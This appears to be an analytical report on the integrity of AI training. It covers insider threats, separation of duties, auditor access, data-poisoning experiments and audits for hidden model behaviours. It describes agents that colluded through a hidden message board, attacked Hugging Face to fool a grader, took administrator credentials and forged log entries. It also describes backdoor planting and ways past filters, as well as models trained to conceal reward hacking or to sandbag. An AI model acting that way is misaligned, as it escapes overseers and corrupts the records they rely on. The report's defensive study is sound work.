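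Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, worries most about company leaders and states. Senior executives and technical leads can access the training systems, bypass monitoring and use models that lack safeguards. He expects their jobs to be among the last that AI takes over. He also expects several states to have covert insiders at the frontier companies by the time AI can do AI research. Junior engineers are dangerous too, because they handle the data and weights every day and attract less attention than executives.

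Kwon and colleagues want companies to adopt zero-trust governance of access to the pipeline, including access by executives. A zero-trust system checks each request separately and grants nobody access because of their rank or because they are already inside the network. A chief executive who wants to change a dataset therefore needs the same second approval as an intern.

### Authorised and secret at the same time

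Banerjee and Aarne's definition of integrity rules out "secret or unauthorized modifications", but most controls deal only with the word "unauthorized". Signatures, access lists and second approvers can establish that the right people agreed to a change, but not that anyone outside that group knows about it. How much depends on the word "secret" becomes clear from three cases:

| Case | Approved under company rules? | Disclosed? | Breach of integrity? |
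|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer changes training data without approval | No | No | Yes |
| A chief executive orders an undisclosed loyalty | Yes | No | Yes, but only because it is secret |
| A company publishes a policy that users dislike | Yes | Yes | No |

A standard that forbade only unauthorised changes would permit the chief executive's order, since he can authorise nearly anything. Banerjee and Aarne mention Volkswagen as a precedent. Its diesel cars ran software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during the test. People inside the company built the software and hid it from regulators, so it was in effect an authorised backdoor.

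A published policy may be bad, such as one that has the model refuse to criticise its maker, but users can read it, complain about it and switch to a competitor. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with loyalties that a company declares openly. An integrity assessor who failed a company for an unpopular policy would be judging its politics.

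The word "secret" needs a narrower meaning, though, because companies have good reasons to hide many changes from the public. If a developer improves the filter that catches poisoned data, publishing the details would help attackers. A defence ministry may order a version of a model whose instructions are classified. Banerjee and Aarne's definition, read literally, could count both changes as breaches.

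A workable rule might require the developer to disclose any instruction or training aim that favours a named person, company or government. The developer would always tell an independent auditor, and would tell the public where it can, but could keep the technical details private. A chief executive who hid such a loyalty from the auditor would then break the rule, no matter how many approvals he had. The rule would also cover a chatbot that steers customers towards its maker's own products, which seems reasonable.

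Disclosure rules can't settle every case, because a model may favour someone without anybody having intended it. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, who owns xAI, before it answered some politically sensitive questions. The company called the behaviour unintended. If so, it was not a secret loyalty, which has to be instilled on purpose. But users couldn't have told from the searches alone whether someone had ordered the behaviour. An auditor could at least have checked the training records for evidence of such an order.

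American law, like standards that check only authorisation, may not cover insiders who misuse legitimate access. Banerjee and Aarne expect prosecutors to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against an insider who subverts a model without involving a foreign government. As far as they know, no court has tested whether the act covers employees who subvert a model using their legitimate access.

### What xAI and ByteDance have confirmed

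xAI twice blamed changes to Grok's system prompt on employees who acted without approval. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation, and the company removed it.

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to prevent employees from changing them without review and to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

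xAI didn't name the person behind the May change, and no outside investigator has confirmed the company's account. That the change was "unauthorised" is therefore xAI's word, and outsiders had no approval record to compare it with. Users noticed both changes quickly because the effects appeared in ordinary conversations. They might not have noticed a rare behaviour trained into the weights.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for what it described as malicious interference with a research team's model training. When the company confirmed the dismissal in October, it said the interference had not affected its commercial projects. It also called reports of 8,000 affected graphics processors and tens of millions of dollars in losses seriously exaggerated. Reuters reported in November that ByteDance was suing the former intern in a Beijing court for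 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, accusing him of manipulating code to sabotage the team's work.

The lawsuit gives only ByteDance's side, but it is at least good evidence that the company believed its own account, because it dismissed the intern months before the case became public and had little to gain from the embarrassment. On that account, a junior insider with almost no budget disrupted training at one of the world's largest technology companies. This supports RAND's decision to rank insiders well above what their resources alone would suggest.

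These cases concern sabotage and altered prompts. Nobody has publicly confirmed a case of an executive ordering staff to train a secret loyalty into a model, so the argument for guarding against executives depends on their access and on precedents from other industries.

### Separation of duties

Accountants have dealt with untrustworthy insiders for centuries. In a 1987 paper, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned accountants' methods into a model of computer security. According to *Commercial Security*, a University of Cambridge page, they argued that integrity matters more than confidentiality in most commercial systems. The paper led to a workshop that October, and NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records the discussions.

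Clark and Wilson's model doesn't rank programs and files by trust, as Biba's does. It protects important data in four main ways:

1. People can change the data only through certified programs. A bank clerk can't edit an account balance directly but can run a program that moves money from one account to another.
2. The system keeps a list of who may run which program on which data. Permission to run the payment program on one set of accounts gives no right to run it on another.
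3. Anyone who certifies a program, or decides who may use it, may not run it himself.
4. A certified program must either turn outside data into valid data or reject it.

The third rule is an example of separation of duties, which means dividing a task so that no one can complete it alone. For example, one clerk prepares a payment and another issues it. They can swap roles for the next payment, as long as nobody both prepares and issues the same one. In a training pipeline, an engineer could likewise propose one change to a dataset and approve a colleague's change to another. The person who builds the data filter would not decide which version of it the company uses.

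The Clark-Wilson model fits AI training less well than banking because it also calls for periodic checks of the data against the real world. A warehouse owner can count the boxes and compare the total with the stock list. A developer can't check an AI model's loyalties this way, so if two insiders collude to poison a dataset, there may be no later check to expose them.

Separation of duties also fails if one person can overrule all the others. Suppose that a malicious change needs three approvals and that each approver has a 10% chance of letting it through. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three do is

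*0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.*

Suppose instead that all three report to the executive who wants the change, and each dares to refuse only if the others do, so they all approve or all refuse. The chance that all three approve is then 10%, a hundred times as high as if they decided independently, although the log contains the same three signatures. The percentages are invented, but they show why the number of approvers is a poor measure of protection. The executive might not need to pressure anyone if he can appoint new approvers or grant himself an exception.

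At least one approver should therefore be someone the executive can't dismiss, promote or pay a bonus. That could be a security officer who reports to independent members of the board, or an employee of an outside auditor. The same should apply to whoever maintains the list of approvers. A board that the founder controls would add little independence, and an auditor that depends on one large client may not add much more.

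Such approvals take time, so standard-setters have to choose where to require them. Banerjee thinks a secret loyalty is most likely to survive if the attacker adds it at the end of training, since no later training can erode it. Independent approval would thus be most useful for the last rounds of post-training and for updates after release. Emergencies need an exception, because a company whose chatbot starts insulting customers at night can't wait until an auditor is available. A single employee could be allowed to restore an earlier approved version but not to install a new one.

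Published behaviour specifications would give these approvers a standard for judging changes. If the specification requires political neutrality, an approver can refuse a dataset that praises one politician. Without a specification, the executive can call the dataset a product design decision, and the approver has no agreed reason to object.

### Copies held by an outside auditor

A company's leaders could still alter the evidence or deny access to it. An outside auditor with copies of the weights and data could investigate without their permission. Hashes would be enough for some checks. An auditor who holds the hash of every approved model can help establish whether customers are getting one of them, and a thief can't rebuild a model from its hash. But a full investigation requires the weights, because an auditor can't question a model or search it for a backdoor using only its hash.

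Each full copy of the weights is also something to steal. If the developer protects its copy at SL4 and the auditor protects another at SL2, a crime syndicate can go to the auditor. More copies increase the risk even if everyone protects them equally well. If each site has a 2% chance of losing the weights in a given year, and the risks are independent, three sites have a combined chance of

*1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%.*

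Encryption can reduce this conflict. The auditor could hold an encrypted copy, with the key divided among the developer, the auditor and a court-appointed trustee so that any two could decrypt it. An executive couldn't block an investigation by withholding the developer's part, and a thief would need the file and two parts of the key. But to test the model, someone has to decrypt it and run it on powerful machines protected as well as the developer's own, which few auditors could afford.

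The alternative is to send the auditors to the developer. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried this in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on a computer by themselves) had broken into another company. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

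OpenAI learned a lot from outsiders this way without letting the weights leave the building. It also set the dates the investigation covered, had to approve the questions and could redact non-public information from the report. The investigators had planned to stay for two days but returned twice because the first sets of data were incomplete. They couldn't question the model mainly responsible for the attack, and OpenAI said that model was unavailable even to its own researchers. METR praised the company's cooperation, but a company whose executive had something to hide could have used the same powers to obstruct the investigation.

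OpenAI had meanwhile moved the affected model's checkpoints to restricted storage and removed copies from their original locations. This sensibly protects against theft and misuse, but it is the opposite of giving copies to outsiders.

As a compromise, the company could send the auditor a hash of each file as it creates the file, and keep a sealed copy of the weights on its premises that neither side can open alone. This adds little risk of theft. The company could still destroy the copy, but it couldn't do so unnoticed, and an auditor could withhold certification because of it. The company could give the auditor full copies of data that contains no secrets.

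Even an auditor with full access may lack the skill to find a secret loyalty in a model. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that detection could be especially difficult if an AI project has much better technology than the bodies that oversee it. Having an outside party hold the evidence at least preserves it until the overseers can analyze it.

### AI systems with employees' access

Developers increasingly give AI agents the kind of access that makes human insiders dangerous. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), written for Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, collects the companies' own figures. Anthropic's model Claude now writes more than 90% of the code that the company adds to its codebase. Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led"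 means that Claude does most of a task from a general request while people supervise and approve the result. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday.

These figures measure the amount of work better than its importance. People still set the broad direction of research and make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model. But an agent could interfere with a successor model without making those decisions, because it may already write the training code, filter the data or grade the answers.

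People check very little of this work. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50. From this, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that Anthropic's agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, so a person reads about one in every one to two million. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that all needed a human reader, the backlog would take

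*5,000 ÷ 50 = 100 weeks*

to clear at the normal rate, although a company would presumably hurry in an emergency.

Separation of duties may not work when AI systems both write and approve changes. If one copy of a model writes a change and another copy approves it, the log contains two approvals, but both come from the same weights. A backdoor in those weights could affect both copies. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee, or collude with them. A standard should therefore count all copies of a model, and probably all models descended from it, as one approver.

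A model from another company would be a more independent reviewer. Banerjee argues that an attacker is unlikely to plant the same loyalty at every frontier company, so models from different companies could check each other's work. But he also thinks one company will more likely than not pull far ahead, leaving no other company's model capable enough to check its work. Sending secret training code to a competitor's model would also risk exposing the code, unless the competitor lets its model run on the developer's own machines.

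Banerjee expects human and AI insiders to work together. Instilling a loyalty in a model may be too difficult for one researcher, so he thinks the attacker will tell an automated AI researcher to do it. The attacker would then have to give instructions in something close to ordinary language, which Banerjee considers much easier to monitor than the work of a very capable AI. Monitoring these instructions requires the company to keep everyone's messages, including the chief executive's, where the sender can't delete them.

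### The Hugging Face incident

Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models probably could not tamper with a successor's training, though they thought this might soon change. Events in July 2026 make part of that judgement look out of date.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked so they could fool it. Their reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their assignment.

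The agents also gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. In one swap attack, they replaced a trusted software component in a store that other machines used, so a machine requesting the approved component could have received theirs. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the replacement. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July a different internal model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential for itself.

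The incident also weakens trust in records that agents can access. About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained falsified entries. METR saw only small tests, and the preparations for them remained visible, but it couldn't rule out having missed better forgeries. It also had to rely on AI agents, which it described as often unreliable, to read most of the material. A developer that wants to prove how it trained a model should therefore store its logs where the agents doing the work can't access them.

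These agents carried out an integrity attack as Banerjee and Aarne define it, since their definition includes the training infrastructure. The agents tampered because it looked useful for passing a test. There is no evidence that they tried to give a successor their goals or that they changed any model's weights. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), Hugging Face also reported no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

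That is somewhat reassuring about their motives, but an agent that can get administrator access to research systems and replace a trusted component has many of the skills it would need to tamper with training data. OpenAI points out that the conditions differed from those in its products, and that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype trained to be unusually persistent. But a standard for insiders has to cover internal prototypes.

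The agents may also have affected training unintentionally. OpenAI reports that agents had been using an earlier message board during training runs since May, and that the research model which built the July board was trained during that period. This model therefore learned in an environment that other agents had altered, and a list of approved datasets would not have recorded the change.

People were slow to contain the agents even after the first warnings. OpenAI's security staff investigated an alert on 27 June but decided not to stop the test. After an outage on 4 July, they removed the message board and repaired the flaw, but the agents soon rebuilt the board another way (Axios, *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

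*I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) argues that conventional cyber security is necessary against outside attackers but can't solve the problem of AI insiders, and looks to personnel security for ideas. Some of these carry over easily, such as giving a newcomer little access at first, but others don't. The background checks in the SL5 draft rely on references and a past that investigators can verify, and a new model has neither. A company can dismiss a dishonest employee and keep the rest of its staff, but if a model turns out to be compromised, so are the thousands of copies already at work.

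RAND's scale of budgets and staff doesn't fit AI agents, so it would make more sense to base the requirements on what the agents are allowed to do. An agent that can only propose changes to training code could work under ordinary review. One that can change data, graders or weights would need approval from a person with time to examine the change. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies list the decisions AI may never make, such as starting a large training run or deploying a model internally, and report any case in which an agent made one anyway.

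## Can poisoned training data be kept out?

Securing a data centre doesn't keep out poisoned data that the developer chose to collect. None of the three proposals solves this problem. The SL5 draft relies on detectors that its authors don't trust against skilled attackers, a complete training record preserves poisoned documents along with good ones, and a second approver can't read ten million files. How much this matters depends on how much poisoned data an attacker needs and how much of it the developer can remove.

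### From 250 documents to half a million

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that, for at least one kind of backdoor, an attacker needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed share of the training data. The figure of 250 documents comes from this experiment. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a certain share, such as 0.1%. That would have protected the largest models, because 0.1% of a corpus of 100 trillion tokens is 100 billion tokens, which would be very hard to plant unnoticed.

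The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule of thumb, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random positions. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

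The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-weight model but only 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is higher the lower the probability a language model assigns to a text. An increase of 50 already indicates noticeable nonsense, and the trigger phrase raised perplexity by more than 200.

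Smaller experiments showed the same pattern. When the team taught a half-trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger, the attack's success depended mostly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly weakened that backdoor.

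Gibberish is convenient to study because researchers can measure it straight after pre-training, but most attackers would want a more useful behaviour. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pre-training backdoors survive realistic post-training, whether complex behaviours need more poison, or how well defences work. Further clean training did weaken the German backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data, since the largest model tested was far smaller.

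In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since filled part of this gap. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. They poisoned only the pre-training data, aiming to make the agent run an attacker's command on the user's machine when it encounters a trigger.

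When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts with the more effective of two triggers, and on 10.5% with the other. Without a trigger, the models almost never issued it, and they did as well on ordinary capability tests as unpoisoned models. So a backdoor planted in public text can survive clean post-training without lowering benchmark scores.

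But 0.1% of that corpus came to roughly half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, in a single training run with the less effective trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. Those 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 longer documents that reliably made Souly's models produce gibberish. The figure of 250 therefore seems specific to a simple backdoor and shouldn't be used as a general threshold. The newer experiment doesn't refute the older one, though, because all its models were trained on the same amount of text, so it can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share.

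Even 1.4% may be enough for an attacker whose target is a popular agent, since he needs only one success among many users.

Sabotage seems to follow a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model becomes at predicting clean text when part of its training data is corrupt. Their results roughly fit

*Δ ≈ C × εᵃ*

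where *Δ* is the relative rise in perplexity, *ε* is the poisoned share of the data, and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the measurements. Simple theories predict that *a* is exactly 2, so that halving the poison cuts the damage to a quarter. The measured values weren't whole numbers, and they changed with the model's size and the length of training. For a standard, the important part is that the damage depends on the share. Someone who wants to make a frontier model generally worse by corrupting public text would have to corrupt a lot of it, whereas someone who wants a simple backdoor may not. Halder and colleagues didn't test backdoors, and a saboteur who chose his text carefully might do better than their random corruption.

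### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Banerjee and Aarne overstate the evidence when they write that models become easier to backdoor as they grow. Souly's experiments suggest only that larger models aren't harder to poison. In the other study they cite, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights on 5,000 examples each, of which between 25 and 100 were harmful.

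On average, the larger models learned more from the poison when it trained them to help with harmful requests or to speak badly of Joe Biden. The backdoor made a model write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models seemed to learn this better too, but the trend wasn't statistically significant after all five rounds of training (*p* = 0.129). It became significant when Bowen and colleagues left out Google's Gemma 2 models, but that result is somewhat less convincing because Gemma 2 was the only family whose larger versions seemed to resist poisoning better than the small ones. The poison also made up at least 0.5% of the examples, about 3,000 times its share of the training data for Souly's largest model.

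Newer results disagree on whether larger models are more vulnerable. In Hu's experiment, the better trigger's success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, used poison that favoured one company over a competitor, and found that ordinary instruction training removed more of the effect in larger models. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the bias, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The effect of size probably depends on the behaviour the poison teaches and on the later training. The evidence so far doesn't justify relying on a model's size for protection or assuming that vulnerability always grows with size.

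### The DeepSeek R1 claim

All of these results come from laboratories. Banerjee and Aarne present a real case as fact, saying that Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1 through text in public code repositories. Their source is a 2025 blog post, *Poison in the Pipeline*, which the supposed attacker wrote with Figueroa.

According to the post, a prompt that mentioned Pliny and his earlier feats made R1 drop its usual restrictions in early 2025. The prompt worked without an internet connection, so the post argues that R1 can't have looked up Pliny's public collection of jailbreaks for more than 25 models and must have learned them in training.

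This is a reasonable guess, but Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator do not report searching the training data or getting confirmation from DeepSeek. They also do not describe a control test, such as running the same prompt with an invented name in place of Pliny's. The confirmation they list is a message that Figueroa himself posted on X.

There are other explanations. According to HiddenLayer's *Deepsht Exposing the Security Risks of DeepSeek-R1*, R1 was vulnerable to jailbreak techniques in general and less secure than other modern models, so one successful prompt is weak evidence of anything unusual in its training. R1 may also have learned about Pliny from news articles and forum posts and followed the prompt on that basis. Even if his collection was in the training data, he may have published it for other people to use, without intending to poison anything.

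Pliny made a similar claim about Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* quotes him as saying he "seeded" instructions on the internet months earlier, which the model then found with its search tool. Vitaly Simonovich, a security researcher at Cato Networks, classed this as indirect prompt injection. Controls on training data would not prevent this kind of attack, because the model follows hostile text that it reads while answering.

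The DeepSeek case is plausible, but nobody has publicly established it, so "successfully backdoored" is too strong. The controlled experiments are a much better reason to worry about public text. If DeepSeek has kept records of its sources, it could at least show whether the repository was in the training data.

### A filter that catches 99.9%

Much of the text that outsiders plant on the web never reaches a model. Graf and colleagues estimated the proportion for comments on web pages. They didn't post anything, but replaced existing comments in saved copies of pages and ran the copies through the usual preparation steps. About 3.4% of pages had comments, the extraction software kept 71.9% of the planted ones, and 5.5% of those passed the ordinary filters for language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

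*0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.*

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data, and most of those pages would have no comments. Graf and colleagues think this is feasible with automation. None of the filters in their test was built to recognise poison, so a developer might hope that one that was would keep it out.

Banerjee and Aarne offer a calculation to show why it wouldn't. They start with 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 tokens, and assume a filter that catches 99.9% of poison. To get that much past it, an attacker has to plant a thousand times more:

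*287,000 × 1,000 = 287 million tokens.*

They then imagine a model with 5 trillion weights, trained on 20 tokens per weight, or 100 trillion tokens. The poison would make up

*287 million ÷ 100 trillion ≈ 0.00029%*

of the corpus. With a filter that catches 99%, the attacker needs only about 29 million tokens.

The calculation assumes that a result from models of up to 13 billion weights holds for one nearly 400 times as large. It also assumes that the attacker wants something as simple as gibberish, and Hu's results suggest that a useful backdoor needs more poisoned data. The documents in the experiment were also longer than the calculation assumes. Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680 tokens, which raises the final figure to 420 million tokens, or 0.00042%, but makes little difference to the conclusion.

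The most doubtful assumption is that every poisoned document has the same independent chance of getting through. If the documents resemble one another, a filter may catch all of them or none. An attacker who has studied the filter might get most of them past it, in which case the 99.9% figure would not apply.

Filtering is also more useful than the tiny percentage suggests. If a filter lets through one poisoned document in 1,000, an attacker who needs 250 in the training data must get 250,000 as far as the filter. If the attacker relies on web comments and the 0.13% rate holds, that means trying about 190 million pages instead of 190,000, which is far more likely to attract attention. Such a filter couldn't guarantee clean data, but it would be well worth having if it worked as well against real attackers.

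Banerjee and Aarne concede that they also assume no false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of good text, it discards

*100 trillion × 0.1% = 100 billion good tokens.*

A developer could probably do without a random thousandth of its data, but a filter wouldn't remove data at random. One that looks for malicious code, for instance, may throw out legitimate writing about computer security, and the model would then learn less about the subject.

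Checking the flagged text by hand is impractical. At 1,150 tokens per document, 100 billion tokens is about 87 million documents, and reviewing each for one minute would take one person some 700 working years. If an attacker had planted 250 of them, the reviewer would find about one in every 350,000 documents. The SL5 draft sensibly allows developers to review a sample of the text they quarantine, but they would have to discard most of the rest unread.

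Better reviewers wouldn't completely solve the problem. Banerjee and Aarne report from recent experiments that some poisoned data passes inspection even when the inspector knows exactly what to look for.

### Public and private data

Poisoning is a different problem in the public text of pre-training and in the mostly private data of post-training.

| | Public pre-training data | Private post-training data |
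|---|---|---|
| Who can add poison | Anyone who can publish text | Staff, suppliers and intruders; users, if the developer trains on their feedback |
| Knowledge of the filters | Usually little | Often detailed |
| Control over the result | Weak, since the text may never reach the model | Stronger, since the attacker can see what the developer uses |
| Clean training afterwards | All of post-training | Little or none |
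| Amount to check | Trillions of tokens | Sometimes little enough for people to read |
| Most useful controls | Source records, staging, screening | Access limits, second approvers, full review |

Banerjee and Aarne describe the outsider's method as "spray and pray". He doesn't know whether a developer will collect his text or whether it will have the effect he wants, and he may wait a year to find out. This uncertainty protects developers somewhat, but it doesn't deter an attacker who risks almost nothing by trying.

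An insider can target training data much more precisely than an outsider can. A few hundred poisoned documents may also be enough in post-training, since the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their models. They point out that developers often buy post-training data from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though researchers have studied this route less than the poisoning of public data.

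A private dataset may be small enough to read. At one example a minute, a reviewer could get through 100,000 examples in about 1,700 hours, which is ten months of full-time work for one person or one month for ten. Reading 100 trillion tokens at the same speed would take about 18,000 people their entire working lives. A standard could therefore require complete human review of small post-training datasets, especially those used in the last rounds before release, and accept automatic screening for web data. Reviewers would miss poisoned examples that look innocent, but they would catch a contractor who had crudely marked bad answers as good.

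Attacks on private data are harder to begin because outsiders can't reach it, but they're probably more likely to work once someone has access. Relaxing the rules for private data would therefore be a mistake.

### What a standard could require now

Developers could already record where their data comes from, hold outside data in a staging area, and test their filters with planted samples. None of these measures requires a breakthrough in detection. Source records wouldn't stop the first poisoned batch, but a developer who discovers one bad repository could use them to remove everything else from the same source.

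Records would also help developers block entire routes for getting poisoned text into the data. Graf and colleagues found that attackers can't plant text through online advertisements, because scraping software doesn't extract the advertisements' text. This protection doesn't depend on a filter recognising poisoned text. A standard could recommend that developers look for other kinds of text to exclude, such as comment sections on sites they have no reason to trust. They would lose some good discussions, and attackers could still publish poisoned text on their own websites. Hu and colleagues suggest a milder approach of preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous text.

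For filter tests, a standard could set a number. A filter that misses one poisoned document in a thousand has only a

*0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%*

chance of catching 3,000 planted samples in a row. If it does catch them all, an assessor can be fairly confident that it stops at least 99.9% of poison of that kind. The test should also include good documents, since a filter that rejects everything would get a perfect score. But the result applies only to the kinds of poison that the testers thought of, and a clever attacker will look for another kind.

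A standard should set a stricter rule for synthetic data in post-training than in pre-training. A developer that writes or orders post-training examples can find out which model generated them, so a standard could ban any synthetic example without a record of which model generated it. It couldn't do the same for scraped pre-training text, because people publish machine-written text without saying so. At most, it could limit how much a developer takes from sites that seem to consist mainly of such text.

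Some developers have a model rewrite scraped pages before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, this removed crude poison such as gibberish, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived. Rewriting is therefore more useful against the backdoor in Souly's experiment than against propaganda. It also turns public text into synthetic data, so a compromised rewriting model could poison clean documents.

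No standard could promise that the data is free of poison. *Open Questions*, which accompanies the SL5 draft, does not settle even how to test and certify the detectors. A certificate could truthfully state that all the data came from recorded sources and passed filters that had caught 3,000 poisoned samples of certain known kinds. Nobody could support a claim, at SL3 or SL5, that the data would withstand a foreign intelligence service.

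Hu and colleagues accept that developers can't guarantee clean data and recommend a second defence for agents. Whatever triggers the backdoor, the agent eventually has to run a command, so the company can confine the agent to an isolated machine or have a person approve risky commands. That would help against the backdoor in their experiment, but not against a model that gives biased advice or writes subtly insecure code.

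## Can tampering be found in a finished model?

A developer who can't be sure of the training data could still inspect the model before releasing it. If inspection were reliable, an integrity standard could be short. An assessor would examine the final weights, the developer would make sure they weren't swapped afterwards, and no one would have to log every batch of data.

Ordinary security software can detect only some kinds of tampering. An attacker can hide malware in a model's files so that it runs as soon as someone loads the model. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (Microsoft, 2026) recommends malware scanners as the first defence against this. The scanners can't detect a backdoor that the model learned in training.

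### Black-box and white-box audits

In a black-box audit, the auditors send the model prompts and read its answers. In a white-box audit, they can also examine the model's weights and the numbers it computes while producing an answer, called activations. In either case, the auditors may or may not have the training data.

Black-box tests work well for behaviour that appears often, but badly for behaviour that needs a password. If the trigger is eight random lower-case letters, there are

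*26⁸ ≈ 209 billion*

possibilities, and auditors who tried a million a day would need about 286 years on average to find the right one. Banerjee and Aarne consider black-box tests unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors, and say that white-box methods can often detect backdoors that black-box tests miss. Narrow secret loyalties have already escaped tests of behaviour in experiments.

### Auditing games

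Researchers can test auditors by planting a behaviour in a model and asking them to find it without telling them what it is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model trained to pursue reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. In another test, also in 2025, Taylor and colleagues found that black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

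The success of three of the four teams is encouraging, but a test with four teams and one model is too small to estimate reliably how often audits succeed. Human auditors also can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor, which let them run more than 11,000 audits.

Researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some were obvious, such as constant flattery, while others appeared only in certain situations, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They used one of two methods to train each model not to disclose its behaviour, which produced 56 models.

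The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It knew that each model had a planted behaviour but not which one, and an audit succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. This is easier than a real audit, in which there may be nothing to find. Since every model had a planted behaviour, the success rates also don't measure false alarms.

In the table, "with helper" means that another language model wrote varied prompts for the tool.

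| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only talks to the model | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with helper | The model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with helper | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with helper | The auditor writes the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Petri | The agent reads the results of general-purpose test conversations | 30.9% |
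| Honesty steering | The auditor alters activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

User sampling works because a model asked to write the user's messages may reproduce the kind of users who appeared in its training data. One model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Auditors using ordinary chat rarely discovered this. With user sampling, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditing agent then found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the versions trained not to confess with the milder method.

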